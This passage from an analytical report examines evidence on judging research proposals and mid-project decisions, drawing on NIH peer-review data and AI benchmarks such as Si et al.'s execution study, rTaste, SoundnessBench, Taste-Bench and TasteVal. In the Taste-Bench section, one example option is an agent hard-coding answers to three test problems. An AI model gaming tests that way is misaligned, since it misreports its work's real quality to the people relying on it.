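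Fang and colleagues also suspected that part of the correlation was an artefact, because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while tougher competition meant later grants needed better scores. The economists had largely dealt with this by comparing grants within the same year. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could save time by identifying the best fifth of applications and letting the agency choose among them at random or by its own priorities.

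### The proposals that nobody carried out

Both analyses cover only funded grants, which may make the committees look worse than they are. Suppose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with results across all applications, and both followed a bell curve. If the agency funded only the best-scored fifth, the correlation among funded grants would be about 0.26, because their scores would be similar. By the same calculation, the correlation of about 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found would correspond to about 0.19 across all applications. The committees may therefore be better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones.

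Nobody can tell from the funded grants whether high scores predict success, or how many excellent proposals the committees turned down. Following the rejected applicants doesn't solve the problem, because a grant helps a researcher produce more papers whatever the quality of the proposal. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH, wrote in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that nobody had yet shown that its scores predict results.

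A 2009 stimulus law gave researchers a partial way to study proposals that would normally go unfunded. The NIH unexpectedly had more money and spent some of it on projects it had previously left unfunded. *Project selection in NIH* (2015) compares these with projects funded in the usual way, which had higher average quality and more varied results. *Does NIH select the right healthcare ventures through the SBIR grant program?* used the same event to study grants to small businesses. As Gowder summarises it, the 479 regular awards did about as well as the 19 extra ones, or slightly better. Nineteen is a small sample, and the extra projects in both comparisons were probably near misses, so the proposals that committees liked least remain untested.

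### The same ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided the problem of missing outcomes by paying researchers to carry out ideas they had not chosen. The ideas came from an earlier study in which human experts and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proposed new ways of prompting language models, and reviewers had scored the proposals. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the topics that researcher knew. Nineteen of the ideas came from the human experts and 24 from the AI agent.

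The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change |
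|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria. After execution they scored lower on all four, although with only 43 projects these final differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and this difference is statistically significant on every criterion. The drop was smallest for novelty, which a reader can judge fairly well from a description, and among the largest for effectiveness, which depends on the results.

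Reviewers gave both groups similar marks for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea, so poor execution does not seem to explain the fall. The comments that Si and colleagues collected suggest that scores fell because reviewers had often assumed, before execution, that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether they had. They also noticed missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and badly chosen metrics, which the first reviewers had mostly overlooked. A larger panel would probably have been just as optimistic about the proposals.

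Scores given before execution also did not predict which ideas within each group would turn out better. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that reviewers found more exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards. But with about 20 ideas in a group, each correlation could be off by 0.4 or more in either direction. Disagreement among reviewers would also push the correlations towards zero, even if the first scores had reflected real differences in quality.

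### Predicting which of two methods works better

Effectiveness is easier to study when it has a definite measure. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had judges predict which of two methods did better on a set of benchmarks. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of them, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that included newer work. As with Scientific Judge, an answer counted as right only if the model picked the better method whichever one was listed first. The trained model, combined with a tool for searching earlier papers, was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without training.

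People found the task very hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs in their own area. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Mathematically complex methods that did not work often misled the experts.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model much smaller than GPT-5 on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It picked the higher-scoring idea in 77.1% of 869 test pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5. In more than half of those pairs, the scores were fairly close, about one standard deviation apart. Even if the smaller model made no mistakes on the easier pairs, it must have been right on about 60% of the close ones.

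These results are the best evidence that a judge can predict success from a description. However, in both studies a language model wrote the descriptions from finished papers, leaving out the results. By the time researchers publish a method, they have usually dropped the versions that failed and tuned the one that worked. A description of that final version includes decisions that nobody had made at the proposal stage.

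Wen and colleagues came closer to a director's situation when they tested their system on unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea beat the standard method it was compared with in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Even in this test, the descriptions of the ideas came from papers that the researchers wrote after running the experiments.

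### Models judging their own experiments

In rTaste, Kanke tested how AI models judge research plans before any experiment has run. Six models each received seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026, with their code. Each model worked on each paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies. Each time, it proposed five small experiments that would fit within 45 minutes on a machine with one AI chip. For each experiment, it set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. It then ranked the five by how worth pursuing they were.

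A separate model then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and 412 produced a result. Unlike the NIH data, these results therefore include outcomes for the lowest-ranked proposals. Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment was valid and followed its plan, and how valuable its evidence was. Two other AI judges had searched for earlier work that would make the experiment redundant. Of the experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers thought few researchers would propose.

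An agent's first choice was the auditors' most valued experiment in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Always choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, with the agent's ranking only 3 percentage points better (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents' first choices were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

One reason is that the agents mostly ranked experiments in the order they had written them, and they began with the obvious ones. Of the experiments written first, 61% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had drawn up from the paper alone, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The agents also favoured experiments that were likely to come out as planned. Their first choices passed the threshold in 47% of cases and their last choices in 29%. Experiments with predictable results usually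 teach the team less, though they can still be worth running.

Kanke scored the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability that an experiment would pass its threshold, and *o* is 1 if it passed and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Pass rate in the other six papers | 0.240 |
| New copy of the agent's model, given only the paper and the five plans | 0.198 |
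| The agent that designed the experiments | 0.192 |
| Average forecast of all six models, given only the paper and the plans | 0.179 |

The agents clearly knew something about how their experiments would turn out. But a single agent, which had searched the literature and could read the paper's code, did not predict the results measurably better than a new copy working from the plan. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.021 in the agent's favour to 0.009 in the copy's.

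Passing a threshold is a poor measure of success. On one paper, four plans tested nearly the same hypothesis, and all the reviewers thought all four results supported it. The threshold was a difference of 5 percentage points in three of the plans, which passed, and 8 in the fourth, which failed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

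Every label in rTaste came from an AI model, and there is no human baseline. Two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. The auditors agreed moderately about the value of an experiment, with kappas of 0.56 to 0.69, but poorly about whether it had followed its plan, with kappas of 0.09 to 0.32. In a small check, they caught 8 of 10 planted errors and raised no false alarms on the 10 originals. This is some evidence that they can spot bad work, but not that they rate experiments as a good researcher would. If the auditors and agents are both biased toward tidy, predictable experiments, the 38% figure makes the agents look better than they are.

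Kanke also points out that the agents knew all five experiments would run. An agent might rank more carefully if its ranking determined how to spend a limited budget.

### Judges that approve too much

A laboratory could give a model the easier job of rejecting plans that cannot test what they claim to test. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *SoundnessBench*, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed, without their results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the reviewers' soundness scores. These labels are opinions rather than measured outcomes, but the reviewers had seen the finished experiments.

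Twelve models approved 92% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74% of the unsound ones. A laboratory that ran only the approved proposals would therefore reduce the share that were unsound only from 42% to 37%. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the stricter ones.

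The reviewers' scores might have reflected results that the models were not given. To check, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers label 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 65% of those that the researchers called unsound.

Much of the problem is where the models put the line between sound and unsound, as it was when models assigned pitches to journal tiers. If the models' impressions of sound and unsound proposals follow bell curves of equal width, their average approval rates imply that they would rank a sound proposal above an unsound one about 70% of the time. The rates under strict instructions imply about 64%. So the models can tell the two apart somewhat, and the strict instructions mainly moved the line. The models are better at detecting blatant flaws. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment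 into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%.

### What a short proposal leaves out

The judges in these studies often went wrong because a short proposal leaves open many details that decide the result, and readers fill them in with hopeful guesses.

The researchers who carried out the ideas for Si and colleagues changed or added about three details per project, such as datasets, prompts or comparison methods. One AI proposal relied partly on a dataset that did not exist. Another had excited reviewers because it promised ratings from native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model's ratings instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Si and colleagues dropped another project because the idea was so vague that the researcher would have had to invent the method.

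Implementation matters even when the plan is detailed. In rTaste, the auditors judged 18% of experiments unsound when Claude Opus 5.5 had implemented them, compared with 3% when GPT-6.1 Sol had. The two models worked on different papers, which may explain part of the difference.

The AI agents in *IdeaTaste* had a similar weakness when they wrote proposals, since they matched the broad directions researchers took better than the concrete approaches they used. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and the ideas in them agreed with the later papers only 18% as much as those papers agreed with one another. Expert reviewers also thought the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. However, the human authors had finished their projects, so some of their better approaches may have come from running experiments rather than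 from better taste at the start.

A short calculation shows how much missing details can limit any judge. Let *Y* be the value of the finished project and *x* the text of the proposal. The variation in *Y* splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *x*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *x*)].

The first part is the variation that an ideal judge could predict from the text. The second comes from luck and from details the text doesn't specify. The highest correlation that any score based on *x* can have with *Y* is the square root of the first part's share of the total variation. If the two parts are equal, the limit is 0.71, and under the bell-curve assumption even an ideal judge would put only 75% of pairs in the right order. If the text determines a tenth of the variation, the limit is 0.32, and the ideal judge would order 60% of pairs correctly.

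A low success rate can therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the proposal contains too little information. More training helps a poor judge, but when information is missing, the director needs a more specific plan or a small pilot experiment. No study here measures how much each cause contributes. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, the trained system beat the experts on the same pairs, so those experts had probably not reached the limit of what can be predicted from the proposals.

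### What the results mean for the four claims

Some evidence supports using independent scoring as a filter. NIH committees scored applications well enough to improve the average output of a large group of grants, and they may be even better at removing weak applications. But the results give a director little reason to trust the highest score when choosing a single project.

Comparing proposals has not been shown to solve this. The agents in rTaste could see all five of their experiments at once but did not measurably improve on the order in which they had written them. Wen et al. and Mule et al. only compared proposals in pairs, so their results can't show whether scoring each proposal on its own would have worked as well. If a proposal is missing a detail, a second proposal is unlikely to supply it. Comparison could still help a director find projects that work well together, but none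 of these studies tested that.

The case for judging options in light of past results is stronger. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of real experiments from nine research settings to test how well models predict how much various changes would improve AI training and other parts of AI development. Giving a model knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27. This could help more than switching models or having the model reason for longer. Knowledge from other settings also helped, so a judge can learn from projects that are only similar.

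The claim that the judge must have done the work remains mostly untested. The rTaste forecasts count slightly against it, since a new copy of the agent that read only the paper and the plan predicted the results about as well as the agent that had designed the experiment. But the designer had not run anything yet, and it had little private knowledge because each plan had to be complete enough for another model to carry out. For a fairer test, researchers like those in the study by Si and colleagues could predict their final results after 50 hours of work, and outsiders who had read their notes could predict the same results.

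## Choosing the next experiment in a project under way

A director halfway through a project has a record of what the team has tried and found, which reviewers of new proposals lack. Several studies from 2026 test whether AI models can use such a record to choose the next step. The studies take their labels from work that people or AI agents have already done.

### How hindsight labelling works

The tester cuts the record of a finished project at a decision. The model under test reads only the part before the cut, then either picks one of two directions or writes its own next step. The tester scores the answer using the rest of the record. This takes far fewer resources than carrying out new proposals, and it can work without an expert's opinion.

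But the record shows only one outcome of each decision. In the arithmetic example, Scale is the right choice when *p* is 0.9, yet one time in ten the effect is a fluke, and anyone judging by the outcome would count Scale as a mistake.

Comparing two attempts at the same task helps, but luck still affects the label. Suppose one direction succeeds with probability *a* and the other with a lower probability *b*, and the tester keeps pairs of attempts in which exactly one succeeded. The label names the better direction with probability

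*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)].

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5, the label is right 90% of the time. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it is right only 69% of the time, so even a judge who always picked the better bet would be marked wrong on almost a third of such pairs. The labels are least reliable when the two options are close, which is also when a director most needs help deciding.

The tester's choice of decisions matters even more. An agent might make 100 choices between two directions, get 70 right, and later reverse the other 30. If the tester collects only the reversed choices, another judge who would have made the same 100 choices scores 0, despite being right 70% of the time. The score therefore doesn't estimate how often a judge would be right in an ordinary project. Testers still have a good reason to collect reversals, because they are easy to find in a record and show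 which direction was worse.

### Taste-Bench

Pan and colleagues built Taste-Bench from two collections of agent runs. One contains 2,677 attempts at software tasks by agents using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The other contains 1,132 runs by older models on AI research tasks, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had made public.

Some of the decision forks come from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other. GPT-5.6 Sol read both attempts and looked for the point where they took different approaches. The rest come from detours within a single run, where the agent tried one direction, hit a visible failure such as an error message, and then finished the task another way. In both cases, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a short, neutral description of each direction.

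In one research fork, an agent had to repair a language model with a damaged embedding table, the part that turns words into numbers. The agent had found that the damaged entries were on average about half the size of those in a smaller, healthy model. It could either search for the best factor by which to scale the whole table, or retrain the table and leave the rest of the model alone. The attempt that retrained the table reduced the model's error from about 10.5 to 7.4. The attempt that scaled the table reduced it only to 10.1, even though scaling seems to follow naturally from the measurement.

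Of the 502 forks, 390 are about software engineering and 112 about research. The headline score gives the two subjects equal weight. As with Scientific Judge, a model must choose correctly with the two options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 59.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 59.5%. Claude Opus 5 led on the research forks, with 64.3%.

The 25% baseline makes these scores look better than they are. A model that always picked the same direction in both orders, but had no skill at choosing, would score about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, gave the same answer in both orders on 448 of the 502 forks and was right on 292 of those, or 65%. It therefore has some skill, but its advantage over a coin toss on those forks is about 15 points.

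There is no human score for comparison, because Pan and colleagues do not report how often their two reviewers chose the better direction before reading the outcome. The reviewers looked at 100 forks, including some that the filters had removed. For each fork, they chose a direction, then read what had happened and said which direction had been better. Of the 172 clear verdicts they gave after reading the outcome, 170 matched the label.

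The label can also reflect luck, even when the judges agree about the outcome. The AI judges that checked each fork saw whether each attempt had passed and were asked to say which had produced the better outcome. Pan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to reject forks where the difference came from luck, a crash or poor execution, but it had to decide this from one or two runs, without seeing how often each direction would succeed over many attempts.

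### What the fall in accuracy means

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 sort the forks by how far ahead someone would need to see before the better direction was clearly justified.

| Where the evidence for the better direction is | Forks | Average score of 14 models | Score of GPT-5.6 Sol | Forks that GPT-5.6 Sol missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already in the record | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% | 32 |
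| Several hints in the record are enough together | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% | 93 |
| The next observation shows it | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% | 31 |
| It takes a completed check or more work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% | 54 |

The fall could mean that the information needed to choose doesn't exist yet, in which case no amount of skill could find it in the record. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, which fits this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.2% across all forks at low effort and 56.0% at the maximum. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, went from 43.4% without reasoning to 45.6% at the maximum. Both models reasoned longest on the forks that needed more work, where they did worst. Luna improved from 43.8% to 54.5% on the research forks, but that is a difference of only 12 forks.

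Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the models also made many mistakes when the record was sufficient. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was highest when the evidence came late, but 125 of its 210 misses were in the top two rows of the table, on forks that a better reader of the record should have got right. Some of these may be in the wrong row, because GPT-5.5 had the answer when it judged whether the hints were enough, and hints look clearer in hindsight. That doubt applies less to the 32 misses where the record already contained a decisive fact.

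Missing information doesn't explain the low scores in the bottom row either. If the record gave no clue, a model should be right about half the time, counting its answers in each order separately. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in both orders on 15 of the row's 69 forks. It changed its answer with the order on 54 forks in the whole benchmark, and its accuracy in the bottom row would reach 50% only if 39 of those were there. It probably often preferred the direction that failed.

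The way Pan and colleagues collected the forks would produce this result. Detours make up 330 of the 502 forks, and in each one an agent had already chosen the worse direction. The model reads that agent's work from just before the mistake, and the notes may make the mistake seem reasonable. In forks from pairs of attempts, the model reads the record of the successful attempt. On software tasks, the 14 models averaged 58.1% on forks from pairs and 35.9% on detours. But on research tasks the averages were almost equal, at 50.9% and 50.8%, so the collection method can't be the only influence.

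Pan and colleagues discarded a fork if four AI judges all chose the better direction from the two descriptions, without seeing the task or the record. This filter removed 1,080 of the 1,809 forks that reached it. Before the filter, each judge was right between 76% and 86% of the time on the set of software forks built from pairs of attempts.

This could mean that most mid-project choices don't require any history, but GPT-5.6 Sol also knew the outcome when it wrote the descriptions and may have revealed it in the wording. Some of the losing directions were also plainly bad. In one discarded fork, an agent solving programming problems could either keep its general method or hard-code the answers to three problems and return nothing for the others. So although Taste-Bench measures performance on forks where the descriptions are not enough to identify the better direction, it can't show how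 common such forks are.

### Training a model from hindsight

Researchers can also use a record of which direction worked to train a model as a judge. Pan and colleagues used the 390 software forks to train Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model than the leading ones.

Pan and colleagues used two copies of the model. The teacher copy saw the answer in its prompt and wrote out reasoning that led to it. The student copy saw only what a tested model would see, and training raised the probability it gave to the teacher's reasoning and choice. Training the model only to name the better direction would have supplied just one answer per fork, which the model could memorise without learning why it was right. They divided the forks into two halves with no tasks in common, then trained one student on each half and tested it on the other.

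After training, the students got 47.9% of the forks on the new tasks right in both orders, up from 30.0% and slightly above Claude Opus 5's 46.7% on the same forks. When each order is counted separately, their accuracy rose from 42.7% to 62.4%. It reached 92.9% on the forks used for training, so the students had memorised a good deal, but part of what they learned carried over to the new tasks.

The starting accuracy of 42.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so a student could have gained several points just by learning to distrust whichever direction looked more attractive. That habit would help on a benchmark full of detours but could do harm in an ordinary project, where the attractive direction is often right. Testing the students on forks that nobody had selected for mistakes would show how much of the gain comes from better judgment.

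Pan and colleagues also tested whether better choices led to more work being finished. An agent using the original Qwen3.6-27B attempted 41 software tasks with and without written advice. Each piece of advice described a decision point from earlier runs of the same task, along with which direction to take and which to avoid.

| Advice given to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
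| The student's choice at each fork | 33.7% |
| The correct choice at each fork | 39.0% |

The student was right at 77 of the 98 forks, and its advice produced most of the improvement that perfect advice would have brought. But besides the student's judgment, the notes included where earlier runs had gone wrong and a description of the options, one of which had already worked. They also included an instruction to run the relevant tests before submitting anything, which might have helped by itself. Pan and colleagues did not test notes whose directions were chosen at random or by the untrained model, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the student's judgment. A director starting a new line of research would also not have a list of the forks ahead.

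### Detours in real research sessions

Taste-Bench uses records of AI agents working alone, whereas Anthropic tested its models on records of its own researchers' work. It published the results in June 2026, in an essay that Axios covered in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The records came from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

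Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. A model read the session up to that point and wrote what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With only 129 moments, each figure could be off by about eight points in either direction.

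Unlike Taste-Bench, this test requires the model to think of a next step as well as recognise a good one, which is closer to a research director's job.

But the test favours the model by design. It uses only cases where the researcher's choice had worked out badly, while the model's suggestions were not selected in this way. Anthropic says the results are not a like-for-like comparison of models and people, and uses the human choice as a fixed baseline for measuring progress between models. The selection matters less for that purpose because every model faced the same cases.

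To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases, so it does not simply favour text written by another Claude. But these moments were also selected, in a way that favours the researcher.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of how a model would do over a whole session. If a share *m* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be judged better with a probability of about

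0.64*m* + 0.20(1 − *m*).

If a fifth of the decisions are detours, this is 29%, and it passes 50% only if more than two thirds are detours. The calculation is only a guide, because real sessions also contain many moves that are neither strong nor detours, and the 20% is approximate and covers several models. Still, a laboratory that replaced all its researchers' choices with the model's would probably have been worse off in April 2026, even though the model won most of the comparisons that Anthropic highlighted.

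The judge's hindsight is also incomplete, because nobody carried out the model's suggestions in Anthropic's sessions and only the researcher's steps have known results. In Taste-Bench, by contrast, agents tried both directions at every fork. A suggestion that sounds sensible might have failed for a reason that only trying it would reveal, just as the AI proposals in the study by Si and colleagues looked better before execution than after. The judge may also reward suggestions that point toward the eventual solution, even if the researcher had no good reason to look there yet.

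This test is relevant to the claim that only the person doing the work can direct it. The researchers knew things about the project that they had never typed, yet models that had only the transcript suggested what the judge considered a better step at many of the detours. A written record is therefore sometimes enough for an outsider to catch a researcher's mistake. The 20% figure could reflect something important that the researchers knew and the transcript left out, but it could equally reflect the models reading the transcript less well than a good researcher would.

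### Predicting what researchers did next

In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) drew on a much larger source of human decisions. (They are not the Gong and colleagues who trained models on journal tiers.) Programmers save versions of their code in a repository, and each saved change is called a commit. A research paper's repository can therefore preserve the order in which the researchers changed their method and experiments, including attempts that never reached the paper.

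To build the ResearchTrails dataset, Gong, Gu and colleagues started with about 15,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2025. They looked for code repositories with at least five commits over at least 30 days before the paper appeared, among other conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol read the commits in order, set aside routine programming, and grouped the rest into research decisions, such as replacing a training objective or adding a dataset to the evaluation. A program checked that each decision cited real changes in the code. This produced 13,271 decisions from 599 repositories, with a median of 15 per project. Only about 4% of the papers had a usable commit history, so the dataset represents researchers who save their work often and publish its history.

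In the test, a model reads the earliest decisions in a project and predicts the next one. An AI judge compares the prediction with the actual decision, giving up to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project and up to 2 for taking the same kind of action. Details don't matter, so increasing the batch size to 16 and increasing it to 32 count as the same decision.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast Google model, made better predictions as it saw more of the project's earlier decisions, but the improvement levelled off after about three to five decisions. Gong, Gu and colleagues then studied the harder case of only one, two or three decisions. They tried to make up for the short history with experience from 19 other projects, and tested the model on 134 new ones. The table shows scores averaged over the three history lengths.

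| What the model received in addition to the project's own history | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 |
| Lessons drawn from the other projects' final papers | 1.33 |
| Lessons drawn from the other projects' decisions, in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| The full decision histories of the two most similar projects | 1.44 |
| Lessons drawn from the other projects' decisions, in their real order | 1.62 |

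Shuffling the decisions removed more than nine tenths of the benefit of the lessons. A second AI judge gave higher scores throughout, but the pattern was nearly the same. The model therefore benefited mainly from learning which decisions tend to follow which, and a finished paper mostly hides that order. However, Gong, Gu and colleagues shuffled the histories of the 19 other projects, not the history of the project whose next step the model had to predict. They therefore didn't test whether a judge needs to read the current project's record in order.

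The lessons are ordinary written rules. According to one, if a project has data but no way to score results, the next decision will probably be to define a measure. According to another, researchers who have just introduced a method with one obvious setting will probably vary that setting. When no rule clearly applies, the model should predict another change to whatever the researchers changed last. So at least some of what researchers learn by working through projects can be written down and passed to a model that has never run one.

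But these rules describe habits, and the score measures how closely a model matches what the authors did, not whether they were right. Suppose the authors spent a month on a comparison from which they learned nothing. A model would get full marks for predicting that comparison and might get none for proposing an experiment that made it unnecessary. This matters in practice because the authors later dropped or replaced about a quarter of the decisions. Every project ended in an accepted paper, so the authors' choices were probably better than random ones, and a model that predicts them has learned something about competent research, though not necessarily how to improve on it.

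The predictions were not very close either. To check the judge, Gong, Gu and colleagues had another model write plausible decisions that acted on a different part of the same project. The judge gave these an average of 2.39, well above the 1.62 for the best predictions. Early in a project there may be many reasonable next steps, and the project's researchers took only one.

Gong, Gu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, first to imitate the recorded decisions and then to score higher with the judge. The second stage raised its average score from 1.20 to 1.51. But this reward, like the label in *IdeaTaste*, could penalise a good idea that other researchers missed.

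### How much history a judge needs

A direct way to answer the question would be to give a judge shorter and longer records of the same project and score its choices by their results, but none of these studies did this. The levelling-off in ResearchTrails is the closest evidence, but it does not show that five earlier decisions are enough to direct research.

One reason is that the histories in ResearchTrails list decisions without their results. The dataset keeps little of an experiment's output beyond the names and sizes of log files. A model could read that researchers had replaced their training objective, but not whether accuracy then rose or fell. A history with results might keep improving predictions well beyond five decisions. The scoring also ignores specific settings, and a long record is probably most useful for predicting those. Still, the levelling-off suggests that a judge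 needs only a few recent decisions to guess what kind of step comes next.

Choosing between two particular directions takes more specific information, though not always much of it. GPT-5.5 judged that the record contained enough evidence at 377 of the 502 forks in Taste-Bench, and that a single fact was decisive at 158 of those. The typical record was 30 to 56 steps long, depending on the kind of fork. In principle, a short summary would have been enough at the 158 forks if it included the decisive fact. But whoever writes the summary must recognise that fact, and GPT-5.6 Sol still chose wrongly or inconsistently at a fifth of these forks when it had the record. A laboratory is therefore likely to gain more from recording its results and failures clearly, and from a judge that reads them well, than from keeping a longer log.

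At the other 125 forks, even a complete record would not have shown which direction was better, but the missing evidence was usually easy to get. The next observation would have been enough at 56 forks, and a quick check, such as one test or a small script, at another 56. Only 13 needed substantial further work. A director in that position does better to get the evidence first than to guess which direction to rank higher. If choosing the wrong direction wastes ten hours and the judge is wrong 40% of the time, a one-hour check that reveals the better direction saves three hours on average. Repeat served the same purpose in the arithmetic example.

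Taste-Bench can't give a model credit for seeing this, because it offers only the two directions and requires the model to pick one.

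## Separating the one who decides from the one who runs the experiments

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn give the model under test, the Researcher, a research problem and a computing budget. The Researcher can request any experiment, including a quick check before it commits to a direction, but a second model, the Coder, has to run it. If only the person doing the work can judge what to try next, this arrangement should lead to bad choices.

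### How TasteVal divides the work

The benchmark has eight tasks in AI development, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no solutions appear online, but they describe one they did not use. The Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) from a pool of about 5 billion from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score measures how well that model predicts good text in all nine languages. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher must decide how many times to repeat the Zulu pages and how strictly to filter the rest.

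In the example, the Researcher first asks for a baseline that gives every language an equal share and filters nothing, and it lists the figures it wants in the report. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment on one data-centre chip. The Researcher never sees the code, but it can watch the metrics as they come in and cancel the run. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time, and the Researcher's own thinking does not count towards the 40.

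Several rules keep the Coder from contributing research judgment. The Coder must not fill in important missing details, try its own variants or explain the results. One AI monitor rejects descriptions that are too vague to carry out without research decisions. Another rejects reports that interpret results or suggest what to do next. The Researcher can also ask another agent, the Liaison, about progress. The Liaison reads the Coder's log but is instructed not to give research advice.

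Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder and budgets. At least two experts attempted each task, after spending 4 to 16 hours on the relevant literature. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The experts needed practice at directing work this way. In the best human attempts, the monitor rejected about 12% of the proposed experiments, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Three quarters of all rejected human proposals left out too much detail. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 hours of computing than in the first 10, so the experts could mostly supply the missing details once they learned what the Coder needed. Collins would call such details relational tacit knowledge. The experts also asked the Liaison a median of 28 questions per attempt. The models asked none in 31% of their attempts and a median of 4 in the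 rest.

### The compute multiplier

TasteVal measures a Researcher by how much computing it needs. Let *s* be the lower of the two final scores reached by the model and the expert. Then

compute multiplier = (hours the expert needed to reach *s*) / (hours the model needed to reach *s*).

If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score, and the model reaches that score after 20 hours and goes on to beat it, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours at a score the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 0.25x. Jaffe and Sherburn combine results with a geometric mean, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average to 1x. The expert's figure for each task comes from the best human attempt, while a model's figure averages six attempts. A model at 1x therefore matches the best of about three experts rather than a typical one.

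Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model, because multipliers can differ by orders of magnitude from task to task. They also measure the newest models partly indirectly, by comparing them with Claude Opus 5.0 and converting the result to human units.

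Working twice as fast can improve results by much less than a factor of two. Opus 5.5's final scores, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, were only 1.14 times as high as the experts'. This measure has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. If progress slows late in an attempt, a small lead in score can take many hours of computing to gain.

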